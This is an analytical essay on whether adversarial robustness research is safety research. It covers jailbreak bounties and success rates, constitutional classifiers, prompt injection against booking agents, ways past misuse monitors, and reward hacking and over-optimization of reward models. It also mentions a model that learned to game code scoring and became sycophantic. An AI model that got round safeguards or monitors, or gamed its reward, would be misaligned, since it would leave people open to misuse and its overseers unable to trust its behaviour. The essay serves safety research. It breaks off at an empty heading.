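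None of these comparisons includes the flagship models of late 2026. Gray Swan has kept repeating its competition with frontier models, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Kelly and colleagues found that the newest models make far fewer mistakes on simple questions, but the earlier competitions are a reason not to assume they are also much harder to attack.

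### Whether intelligence will eventually be enough

Some people argue that the robustness problem will solve itself, because a superintelligent system would not be fooled by a few altered pixels or a string of nonsense. Ren and colleagues list this among the common arguments against working on robustness. It is plausible as a claim about the distant future. People are not fooled by most of the attacks that defeat image classifiers, so resisting such attacks is possible, and longer reasoning has already made some attacks on language models much less effective.

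Their list also includes the opposite argument, that attackers become more capable too and that even highly evolved minds fall for optical illusions. Confidence tricks might be a better comparison, since they work on intelligent people who understand every word. Meaningless strings exploit a flaw in how a model represents text, and Gleave thinks enough adversarial training may remove it. But he thinks attacks that resemble social engineering, in which someone talks the model into playing a role, may become more effective as models learn more about how people behave.

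For deciding what to work on now, whether models eventually become robust matters less than whether they do so before they become dangerous. Gleave asks whether the first models capable of serious, large-scale harm will still be vulnerable to fairly simple jailbreaks. KataGo was superhuman for years before anyone published the ring trick, so a long gap between competence and robustness is possible. The results on reasoning suggest that the gap may be shorter for language models when their instructions are clear. When their rules don't clearly cover a request, there is much less evidence that the gap will close without separate work.

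Failures also become more serious as models improve. A complicated jailbreak tends to make a model worse at the task the attacker wants done, which gives some accidental protection. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models and found that this protection is weaker in more capable models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7 percent. If jailbreaks succeed half as often on a new model but each success does three times as much damage, the expected damage rises by half, even though the model is more robust by every measure in the table of correlations.

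## Robust safeguards and robust task skills

Robustness research can protect a system's ability to do its job when inputs are hostile or unusual, or it can protect the limit on the harm the system does. The difference matters because a jailbroken model can do more damage if it keeps its skills. Research that protects the limit has a much better claim to be safety research.

### Which property survives

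Suppose a school offers a chemistry tutor built on a language model. The tutor should explain chemistry but never help anyone make a nerve agent. If a student asks for homework help in badly misspelled Portuguese and the tutor still explains the homework correctly, its task skill was robust to the unusual input. If someone planning a poisoning asks about nerve agents in the same misspelled Portuguese and the tutor refuses, its safeguard was robust to it too.

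Engineers can easily make a model's task skills robust without making its safeguards robust. An AI tutor that has learned to read misspelled Portuguese, but to refuse harmful requests only in clear English, is more useful both to students and to someone who wants help poisoning a person.

| | Limit on harm holds | Limit on harm fails |
|---|---|---|
| Skill survives | The student gets a good answer and the poisoner a refusal | The poisoner gets accurate help |
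| Skill fails | The student gets nonsense and the poisoner a refusal | Both get nonsense |

As a rough model, the expected damage from one attack is

$$b \times c \times D$$

where $b$ is the probability that the attack gets past the safeguard, $c$ is the share of the model's skill that survives the attack, and $D$ is the damage that a fully skilled answer would do. Research that raises $c$ and leaves $b$ alone makes attacks more harmful.

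The distinction between robust safeguards and robust task skills is most useful for systems that can do harm by being good at something. It is less useful when the danger is incompetence. If a self-driving car fails to see a pedestrian, it fails at its task and breaks a safety limit at once, so better vision makes both failures less likely.

### Skill that carries over when the goal does not

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system's skill carries over to new situations but the goal its designers intended does not. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles well but usually ignored the coin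 and ran to the far right.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in a certain order by following an expert. The researchers then paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner just as skillfully and collected repeated penalties, so it scored lower than an agent that could not move would have.

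These are toy environments, but they show that robust skill can make an outcome worse and that a test of skill alone would miss the problem. A researcher who counted only the obstacles the CoinRun agent cleared would have called it robust. The results also support research on robustness to distribution shift, because such a shift caused the agent's goal to fail. The agent ignored the coin less often when the researchers varied the coin's position in even a small share of the training levels.

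### The argument from misuse

Hostile inputs to language models often come from people who want the model's help. In 2023 the researcher Aidan O'Gara argued that this makes adversarial robustness part of AI safety. Others had already defended it as a way to protect models that supervise other models, and O'Gara added preventing catastrophic misuse as another reason.

O'Gara started from the premise that models may become able to help people cause a catastrophe, most plausibly with a biological weapon, but conceded that the models of the time lacked key information and might be no more useful for this than a search engine. The premise has more support now. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites outside evaluations that found models highly capable in biology and cyberattacks, and cases in which lone attackers used models to plan bombings.

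O'Gara then argued that refusals fail under attack. One automated attack had worked on GPT-4 in 46.9 percent of attempts and on Claude 2 in 2.1 percent. Thousands of papers on adversarial robustness had not solved the problem, and a leading researcher had estimated that about 90 percent of published defenses were close to useless. But O'Gara thought progress was possible, partly because a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for attacks, block accounts and update its defenses. If progress is possible, research on robust refusal would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

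The argument concerns only the limit on harm, since a model can become better at refusing without becoming better at anything else. It assumes the most dangerous models will be ones people can use but not download. O'Gara thought adversarial robustness should make up no more than 5 or 10 percent of the research by people focused on AI safety.

### Managing misuse without robust models

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written mostly by Ryan Greenblatt, began as a reply to O'Gara. Greenblatt agrees that more robust models would help, but thinks a company could manage the risk with models no more robust than GPT-4 or Claude 2. The plan assumes that a small team of non-experts would need hundreds or thousands of answers to build a biological weapon. For biology, the company would take these steps:

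1. Remove most of the relevant biology from the main model's training data.
2. Offer a separate biology model, at perhaps five times the price, to customers who have proved their identity.
3. Use several different monitoring models to look for questions about weapons and for attempted jailbreaks.
4. Have experts read the most suspicious exchanges, ban anyone who is misusing the model, and report suspected terrorists to the police.

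The monitors don't have to be very good. If they catch each dangerous question with a probability of only 5 percent, the chance of catching someone who asks 100 of them is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

With 200 such people, the chance that at least one gets through is still about 70 percent. Greenblatt suggests that the company shut down the service or tighten its checks once more than three investigations are open.

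O'Gara answered that the plan still relies on automated monitors, and that fooling them would make it more expensive or less effective. Without automated monitors, people would have to read everything. Reviewing the messages of a customer who pays $20 a month and sends 300 messages would cost $12.50, if reviewers took 15 seconds per message and earned $10 an hour. Robust monitors might cut that cost by 90 or 99 percent. Greenblatt replied that reviewers would read only the most suspicious 0.1 percent or so. O'Gara accepted that monitors of the time could probably reach the 5 percent standard, but noted that nobody had publicly built and tested such a system, and that models that accept images are harder to defend.

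The 99.4 percent figure also depends on each question being an independent chance of detection. Suppose half of all attackers have found a way to disguise their questions that the monitors never detect, and the monitors catch the other half with a probability of 10 percent per question. The average detection rate is still 5 percent per question, but half of the attackers will never be caught, however many questions they ask. Greenblatt hopes that nobody can find such a disguise without making enough failed attempts to get banned. This is plausible for attackers who have to experiment on the company's own system, but less so for those who can copy a working method from someone else.

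The plan works less well against cybercrime. A company can't remove programming from its main model, and it may be unable to check every programmer's identity. But Greenblatt estimates that 100,000 criminal requests might do less than $100 million of damage, so occasional failures matter less.

Greenblatt and O'Gara disagree about how much robustness a company needs and whether it needs it in the model or in the monitors, but they agree that the purpose is to limit harm. A better monitor helps limit harm even if the model behind it is easy to fool.

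### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has since built a version of the automated part of such a plan. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two filter models, one that checks requests to a chatbot and one that checks its answers. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics and had a language model produce example requests and answers of both kinds. They translated these examples, reworded them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, then used them to train the filters. The answer filter scores the answer again after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

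The filters are meant mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the dangerous questions in a subject. If every question needs its own jailbreak and each takes five hours to find, someone with 100 questions needs 500 hours, but a universal jailbreak has to be found only once. Universal jailbreaks also matter more for amateurs, because they cannot tell whether a single answer is right and need reliable help at many steps.

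To test a prototype of its jailbreak filters, Anthropic offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The company's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months and that nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a less strict version and tested it on 10,000 computer-written jailbreaks. The new filters cut the share that worked from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and computing costs rose by 23.7 percent.

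This easily passes the test that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. Successful jailbreaks fell by more than 80 percentage points, while the model gained no ability and would take longer to recover its cost. The evidence on how well the filters resist human attackers is less clear, because people attacked the prototype, while the later version was tested on a fixed set of prompts. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people attacked a filtered model for about 3,700 hours in total. The model held for five days. Over the next two days, four participants got it to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that it did not change the filters during the demonstration, and that participants had an automatic grader to tell them when they had succeeded, which a criminal would lack.

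### The successor system

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could still break a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer. They replaced the separate filters with one that reads the answer together with the request. To save compute, they added a lighter filter that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the better filter.

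In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the chatbot computes anyway while it writes. If $\psi_t$ is the list of those numbers at token $t$, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

$$\sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. In training, the researchers averaged the scores over several neighboring tokens before this conversion, so that one odd word would not trigger an alarm.

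An attack counted as exposing a high-risk weakness if it drew out answers with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 |
| One filter that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 9 |
| Cheap filter, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 9 |
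| Final version, with probes | 1 | 198,000 | 5 |

These counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the first two systems were equally weak, the second would still lead by this much about one time in four by chance. Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak that made the third system give answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, but experts outside the program did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

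The reduction in refusals and computing costs is much clearer. According to Anthropic, the final version refuses about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and adds about 1 percent to computing costs. At that rate, it would refuse about 5,000 of ten million harmless conversations, compared with 38,000 at the earlier rate.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much the attacks reduce a model's skill. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly. When the questions and answers were disguised as in two of the attacks, its accuracy fell to 49 and 32.3 percent. Training a model to reason just as well through disguised text would make its skills more robust. It would also more than double $c$ for the second attack, and would therefore more than double the expected damage unless the filters improved too.

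### Independent tests in 2026

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models against requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and another 500 chosen by experts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one subject. The cost estimates, including the $14,000 lower limit from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are for finding a universal jailbreak by random search.

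| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 combinations means that up to about 0.3 percent of combinations could still work. If the sample was representative, that could be as many as 300,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers. Adaptive attacks made up most of the attacks that still worked in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), while fixed disguises almost never worked.

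Skilled teams can still break the best safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours in April 2026. The institute also broke Fable 5 within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer tasks. In June, the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 because of reports that researchers at Amazon and elsewhere had jailbroken it, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all public use. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, and its severity remained disputed. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned on July 1 with a new filter said to block the technique in over 99 percent of cases.

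Together, the tests suggest that the best safeguards now stop someone who copies old tricks from a forum, but not a well-equipped team with a few days to work. That is real progress against the amateurs described in the misuse argument. It impressed even Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, who was fairly pessimistic about such defenses until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. But an amateur refused by one model can try another, so the protection also depends on the least protected capable model available.

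Capability is a poor guide to how well a model resists jailbreaks, as was also the case in the public competitions. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on UK AISI's tests, reported that capability scores explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). The time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Breaking a model's safeguards against biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, which fits the effort developers have put into biological safeguards.

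Strong safeguards also make a model less useful. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards cautious, and SecurityBrief UK reports that they block penetration testing, in which security experts attack a client's systems to find weaknesses. A company that wants to check its own network therefore loses a useful tool.

### Models that anyone can download

Companies including DeepSeek publish their models' weights, so anyone can run a copy. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request when they asked directly. With three fairly simple jailbreaks, they got harmful answers 98 to 100 percent of the time in every subject. One was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming. In the formula above,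 both $b$ and $c$ were close to 1.

Struppek and colleagues attacked the model through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added filters. It can't enforce filters on downloaded copies, because a filter is a separate program that anyone running the model at home can leave out. A trained refusal is part of the weights, but the owner of a copy can change those with further training, known as fine-tuning. *Illusory Safety* (2025) showed that fine-tuning could make models comply with harmful requests, including some closed models whose makers let customers fine-tune them. Identity checks, monitoring and bans don't work for downloaded copies either, because nobody oversees their use, and a company can't repair copies it no longer controls. Greenblatt says the access plan does nothing for open models.

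Developers can instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this worked well for openly released protein models, but that fine-tuning might undo the effect. Filtering reduces harm by removing a skill, so developers don't need a robust limit on how people use it.

Open models also limit how long a safeguard on a closed model is useful. UK AISI found that the best open models in 2026 were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, robust refusal on a closed model keeps a given level of skill from criminals for only a few months more. Defenders can use those months to repair their systems. However, O'Gara's assumption that the dangerous models will be closed is true only for the newest abilities.

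### Prompt injection

The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in a prompt injection. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to book a hotel, and a page of reviews contains hidden text telling it to send her passport scan to a stranger. The agent might ignore the text and book the room, in which case its task skill and its safeguard both work. It might get suspicious and stop, which protects her but leaves her without a room. Or it might book the room and also send the scan. She would probably be pleased with the booking and never learn about the scan. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, attackers generally had to cause this last kind of failure.

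This suggests that work on defenses is safeguard research when it makes the agent stop before it sends the scan, and mainly research on task skill when it lets the agent finish the booking when it would otherwise have stopped. To tell the two apart, a test has to report both how often attacks succeed and how often the agent finishes its ordinary work under attack, as the INFUSE benchmark does.

Many defenses improve both safety and task performance. If developers train an agent to distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads, it will leak fewer scanned documents and complete more hotel bookings. A rule that the agent must ask before sending any personal document is more clearly a safeguard, because it works even when the agent has misunderstood the situation. Agents also need ordinary security engineering. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues note in *Breaking agent backbones*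 that agents combine the new weaknesses of language models with the conventional risks of the software around them. Prompt injection can also defeat filters. Anthropic says government testers used it to get past early versions of its classifiers.

Defense against prompt injection counts as safety research by the test of whether it prevents harm. It has a weaker claim than defense against jailbreaks under the counterfactual test, because companies have more commercial reason to do the work anyway. A customer whose passport scan leaks may change companies, whereas the victims of a jailbreak are usually not customers. The claim is stronger when an attack makes an agent harm other people, for example by sending fraudulent messages to everyone in the user's address book.

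### Medical models that should fail safely

A hospital's X-ray model might have to read scans from a new machine that was not in its training data. Engineers could train it to read these scans correctly, which is robust skill, or to recognize that they are unfamiliar and pass them to a radiologist. Suppose 900 of 1,000 scans come from the old machine and 100 from the new one, and the model misreads 2 percent of the old machine's scans and 30 percent of the new machine's.

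| | Errors on familiar scans | Errors on unfamiliar scans | Total errors | Scans for the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 30 | 48 | 0 |
| Train the model to read the new scans | 18 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Pass on 90 of the 100 new scans | 18 | 3 | 21 | 90 |

If the radiologist makes no mistakes, the two remedies prevent almost the same number of errors, so someone who judges research by the harm it prevents has little reason to call only one of them safety research. But the first remedy covers only the machine used in training, while the second also offers some protection against errors on machines the engineers didn't anticipate, as long as the model detects that their scans are unfamiliar.

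Referring a case to a human is safe only if someone is available to take it. In a clinic where the nearest radiologist is a week away, a patient with a collapsed lung may die before the radiologist sees the scan. Limiting harm there requires the model to read the scan itself, so its skill at the task is part of the safeguard.

### Robust safeguards for a harmful operator

A safeguard keeps a system within whatever limits its operator has chosen, and those limits may be bad. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) defines adversarial alignment as a model's ability to keep its intended training objective when someone alters its inputs. The paper notes that models have different objectives. Some are not meant to avoid reproducing copyrighted text, for instance, so a benchmark that penalizes them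 for reproducing it may count a design choice as a lack of robustness.

By this definition, a fraudster's chatbot could be very well aligned. It might pose as a bank, with instructions never to admit that it is a scam. A suspicious customer might try everything he can think of to make it tell the truth. If the developers of the underlying model have made it good at following an operator's instructions under pressure, he will fail and may lose his savings. A government could use the same robustness to stop citizens from getting banned news out of an official chatbot.

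A technique that makes a chatbot reliably follow a limit on weapons advice may therefore make it follow an instruction to lie just as reliably. A developer can reduce this problem by giving its own rules priority over the operator's, so that the chatbot must not deny being an AI or help with fraud, whatever the operator says. But anyone running a downloaded model can remove those rules. Whether research on robust instruction-following makes people safer then depends on who gives the instructions, and measuring robustness cannot show who that is.

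## Reward models and overseers under optimization pressure

Jailbreaks and prompt injections come from people who want a model to fail, but a model can also come under attack without any hostile person involved if developers use its judgments to train another model. Gleave argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that many alignment plans therefore depend on adversarial robustness.

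The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to make chatbots helpful. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the chatbot to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{r}(x,y)\big] - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\hat{r}(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to question $x$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the chatbot $\pi$ has moved from its starting version $\pi_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving.

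The reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons, so it overrates some answers. Suppose one in 1,000 of the chatbot's answers is bad but scores higher than every good one. If developers have the chatbot write 1,000 answers and keep the highest-scoring one, they will keep a bad answer about 63 percent of the time. Training that repeatedly pushes the chatbot toward high-scoring answers has a similar effect. Someone trying to expose the reward model's mistakes would search for overrated answers in much the same way.

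### The main system and its helpers

Gleave distinguishes the main system, which is the AI that will act in the world, from helpers, which are models that help train or check it. The danger that the main system will exploit a helper depends partly on its ability to do so, which grows with its computing power and its knowledge of the helper. The danger also depends on the main system's incentive, which is strongest when training rewards it for getting a high score from the helper. The main system can exploit a helper without intending to, because even a simple training algorithm can find flaws in a much more complicated network.

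| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring answers, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Helping people judge work that is too hard for them (scalable oversight) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Testing or inspecting the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation gets a better rating because the main system only has to match a fixed set of examples. The closest it can come to cheating is memorizing them, which is fairly harmless. But imitation also limits the system to roughly human performance. Testing tools create little pressure to cheat if developers use them once, at the end, but some of that pressure returns if developers adjust the training and retest until the system passes.

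These ratings are subjective, and so are the odds in the essay. In 2023, Gleave put the chance of solving adversarial robustness at 20 percent before transformative AI and 45 percent after it, with a 35 percent chance that it would never be solved. "Solved" meant that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, though smaller failures could remain. Those odds imply an 80 percent chance that developers would have to build the first transformative systems with still-exploitable helpers.

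Gleave was less worried about flaws in the main system itself, because an aligned system that someone can trick is not necessarily dangerous. In the comments on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a reader suggested, and Gleave agreed, that such flaws could even be useful, for instance if people had to jailbreak a deceptive AI to make it reveal that it had hacked a server. The same robustness technique may help safety when applied to a reward model but harm it when applied to the model it trains.

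### How true reward rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of optimizing a language model too strongly against a reward model. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized a language model against those smaller models, and evaluated the results with the gold model.

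One method was best-of-$n$ selection, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks one. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward was close to

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's mistakes take over. True reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$:

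| $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

These values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only illustrate the formula. For best-of-$n$, $d^2 = \ln n - (n-1)/n$, so reaching $d = 5$ would take about 200 billion answers per question. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers, where $d$ is about 3.2. They still saw true reward rise and then fall, because weaker reward models have a higher $\beta$, which makes true reward peak sooner.

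Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different formula, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$. With both methods, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, which Gao and colleagues interpret as improving robustness. A larger language model did not make over-optimization worse, although they compared only two sizes. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas may fail for models that can.

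More human feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 41 percent. In their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, growth in $\ln M$ fit almost as well as its square root, so the exact form is uncertain, but both fit far better than growth in proportion to $M$. They collected all the comparisons before optimization began, so the result doesn't show how much developers gain by collecting new ones as the chatbot changes.

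### Flaws in leading reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for mistakes in three of the best reward models of the time. They trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored above average and another scored very low. One of the three gave high scores to answers that simply repeated the question, another gave high scores to answers without punctuation, and the third accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text. Human judges confirmed 79 to 100 percent of the mistakes, depending on the reward model. For the third model, they confirmed 83 percent, but an AI judge, Llama 405B, confirmed only 24 percent. The same answers may have fooled the AI judge too, which would be a bad sign for plans that use one AI to check another.

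The researchers then added about 1,000 of these bad answers to a reward model's training data and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack stopped working. Chatbots trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. The whole process took about three times the usual computing power.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, combined several kinds of adversarial training, which reduced the success rate of attacks that used a reward model's gradients to swap words from 95 percent to 65 percent. Attacks that used a language model to suggest plausible substitutes still succeeded 97 percent of the time, though they needed more changes. According to *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), its reward model is cautious enough that developers can optimize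 against it without adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### Objections from the essay's critics

One reply is that developers can stop training before true reward falls. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping, and Gleave accepted in the comments that such a penalty might be enough. However, developers need a separate check to know when to stop, because the reward model's score may still be rising as the answers get worse. Bukharin and colleagues warn that small misalignments can easily escape human evaluators. Stopping early also limits the benefit of training. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the maximum gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles it.

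A critic in the comments argued that the reward model only has to be right about the answers the current chatbot gives. If the chatbot starts giving bad answers that the reward model scores highly, people see them, developers update the reward model, and training continues. On this view, poor robustness mainly means that developers need more human feedback, and companies already have good reason to use feedback efficiently.

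Gao and colleagues worked out what updating should achieve under simple assumptions. If developers divide the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model for each, every stage adds $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta \ln(d/k))$. The total is

$$d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

so updating adds $\beta d \ln k$. Ten stages add about $2.3\,\beta d$, and a hundred add twice as much. The calculation supports the critic's claim that updating works, but each further gain of the same size takes ten times as many updates. It also assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

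Gleave agreed that human feedback during training makes failures less severe, but expected the demand for feedback to grow. Today's training may mostly bring out skills a model already has, whereas training a model to outperform people may require teaching it new ones. Correcting a model this way also depends on people noticing its mistakes. In one early experiment, a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. The people giving feedback approved, so more of the same feedback would have made the problem worse.

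Some methods have no separate reward model to exploit. Direct preference optimization, for example, trains the chatbot directly on people's comparisons. The critic thought this should remove the problem entirely. Gleave suspected that it would only hide the problem, and suggested a study like the one by Gao and colleagues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later supported Gleave, finding that these methods also over-optimize and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits their results well. So the problem seems to come from optimizing hard on limited evidence about what people want, whether or not developers train a separate reward model on that evidence.

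The critic also objected that exploiting a reward model is harmless. On this view, a chatbot that learns to leave out punctuation is a worse product, but it isn't trying to take over, and its developers will soon fix it. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behavior might create a part of the model that works against its developers, and that later corrections might train that part to avoid detection.

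A little evidence now suggests that such habits can spread. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to game the scoring of code. The model also became more sycophantic, although nobody had rewarded it for flattery. Sycophancy is very different from hiding a goal, so the critic could still be right about catastrophic risk. But developers can't assume that a bad habit learned from a flawed score on one task will stay confined to that task.

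### Working with helpers that fail

Gleave would rather make alignment methods tolerate exploitable helpers than try to make every helper robust. Many people were already working on robustness, with modest results, while few were working on fault tolerance. The essay compares robustness to fixing security holes in a program, and fault tolerance to limiting what the program can do if someone breaks in.

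Developers could keep the main system from querying helpers that aren't needed for training, so that it can't practice against them. They could also use several different kinds of helper, so that one might detect a problem when the others fail. For a reward model, they could collect human feedback on the chatbot's latest answers, update the reward model, and then retrain the chatbot from an earlier saved version. The retrained chatbot would then never have received a reward for the mistake that people had just corrected. Gleave expected this to need much more feedback than ordinary RLHF, and thought the extra amount could measure the burden of poor robustness.

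Using several reward models works only if they don't share the same flaws. Bukharin and colleagues found that their attacks on one reward model transferred weakly or not at all to the others. But they had trained the attacker to find answers on which two reward models disagreed, so this is little evidence about an attacker trained to fool both at once.

If fault tolerance works, alignment will need less robustness than the essay's argument first suggests. Research on fault tolerance could reduce the risk from exploitable reward models without making any model more robust. Few people would confuse capabilities research with a rule about which models may query each other.

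### Whether a better reward model is a capabilities gain

Companies use RLHF to make chatbots more useful, so a more robust reward model can improve the product. Tamber and colleagues trained one chatbot with an ordinary reward model and another with an adversarially trained reward model. When both chatbots were trained with the stronger of two KL penalties, an AI judge preferred answers from the one with the adversarially trained reward model in 46.1 percent of comparisons and answers from the other in 39.9 percent. Hendrycks and Mazeika count helpfulness as a general capability, so by their list this improvement is a capabilities gain.

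The reward model did not get better at ordinary judgments. A smaller version's average accuracy on standard benchmarks went from 63.3 to 62.9 percent. Chatbots trained with the robust reward models also moved less far from their starting point, which is consistent with their exploiting fewer of the reward models' mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues likewise found only a small improvement in the best performance a chatbot reached, but a much larger one in how long training could continue before it went wrong. Their results look more like safety research, though NVIDIA, where most of them worked, also has commercial reasons to want stable training.

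Gleave admits that the easiest way to make a model more robust may be to make it more capable. Gleave therefore recommends that safety researchers try to close the gap between average and worst-case performance, instead of raising worst-case performance by any means.

How developers use a better reward model also matters. Suppose a reward model's score rises by one point for each unit of $d$, and true reward follows the best-of-$n$ formula with $\alpha = 1$. Researchers then halve $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05.

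| | $d$ | Reward model's score | True reward | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, at the peak | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| After, with the same amount of optimization | 5 | 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| After, optimizing to the new peak | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

If developers optimize no further than before, the chatbot improves and the reward model overestimates it by half as much as before. If they continue to the new peak, the chatbot is twice as good as it was at the old peak, but the overestimate also doubles. A company that relied on the reward model's score to decide whether the chatbot was ready for release would then overestimate its quality by more than it did before the research.

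## Whether more reliable systems are simply deployed sooner

A company that trusts its chatbot more will probably release it earlier, which is the basis of the strongest case against classifying robustness research as safety research. Suppose a bank will let an AI agent approve loans once it makes fewer than one serious mistake in 10,000 decisions. The agent reaches that threshold in 2028 with extra robustness research and in 2030 without it. It is equally reliable at launch in both cases, but with the research, customers get it two years sooner and regulators have two years less to prepare.

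Someone who argues that companies turn each improvement into an earlier launch can still accept nearly all the evidence for the other side. They can agree that adversarial training makes models harder to attack and that rare failures cause much of the harm.

### What Critch's rating covers

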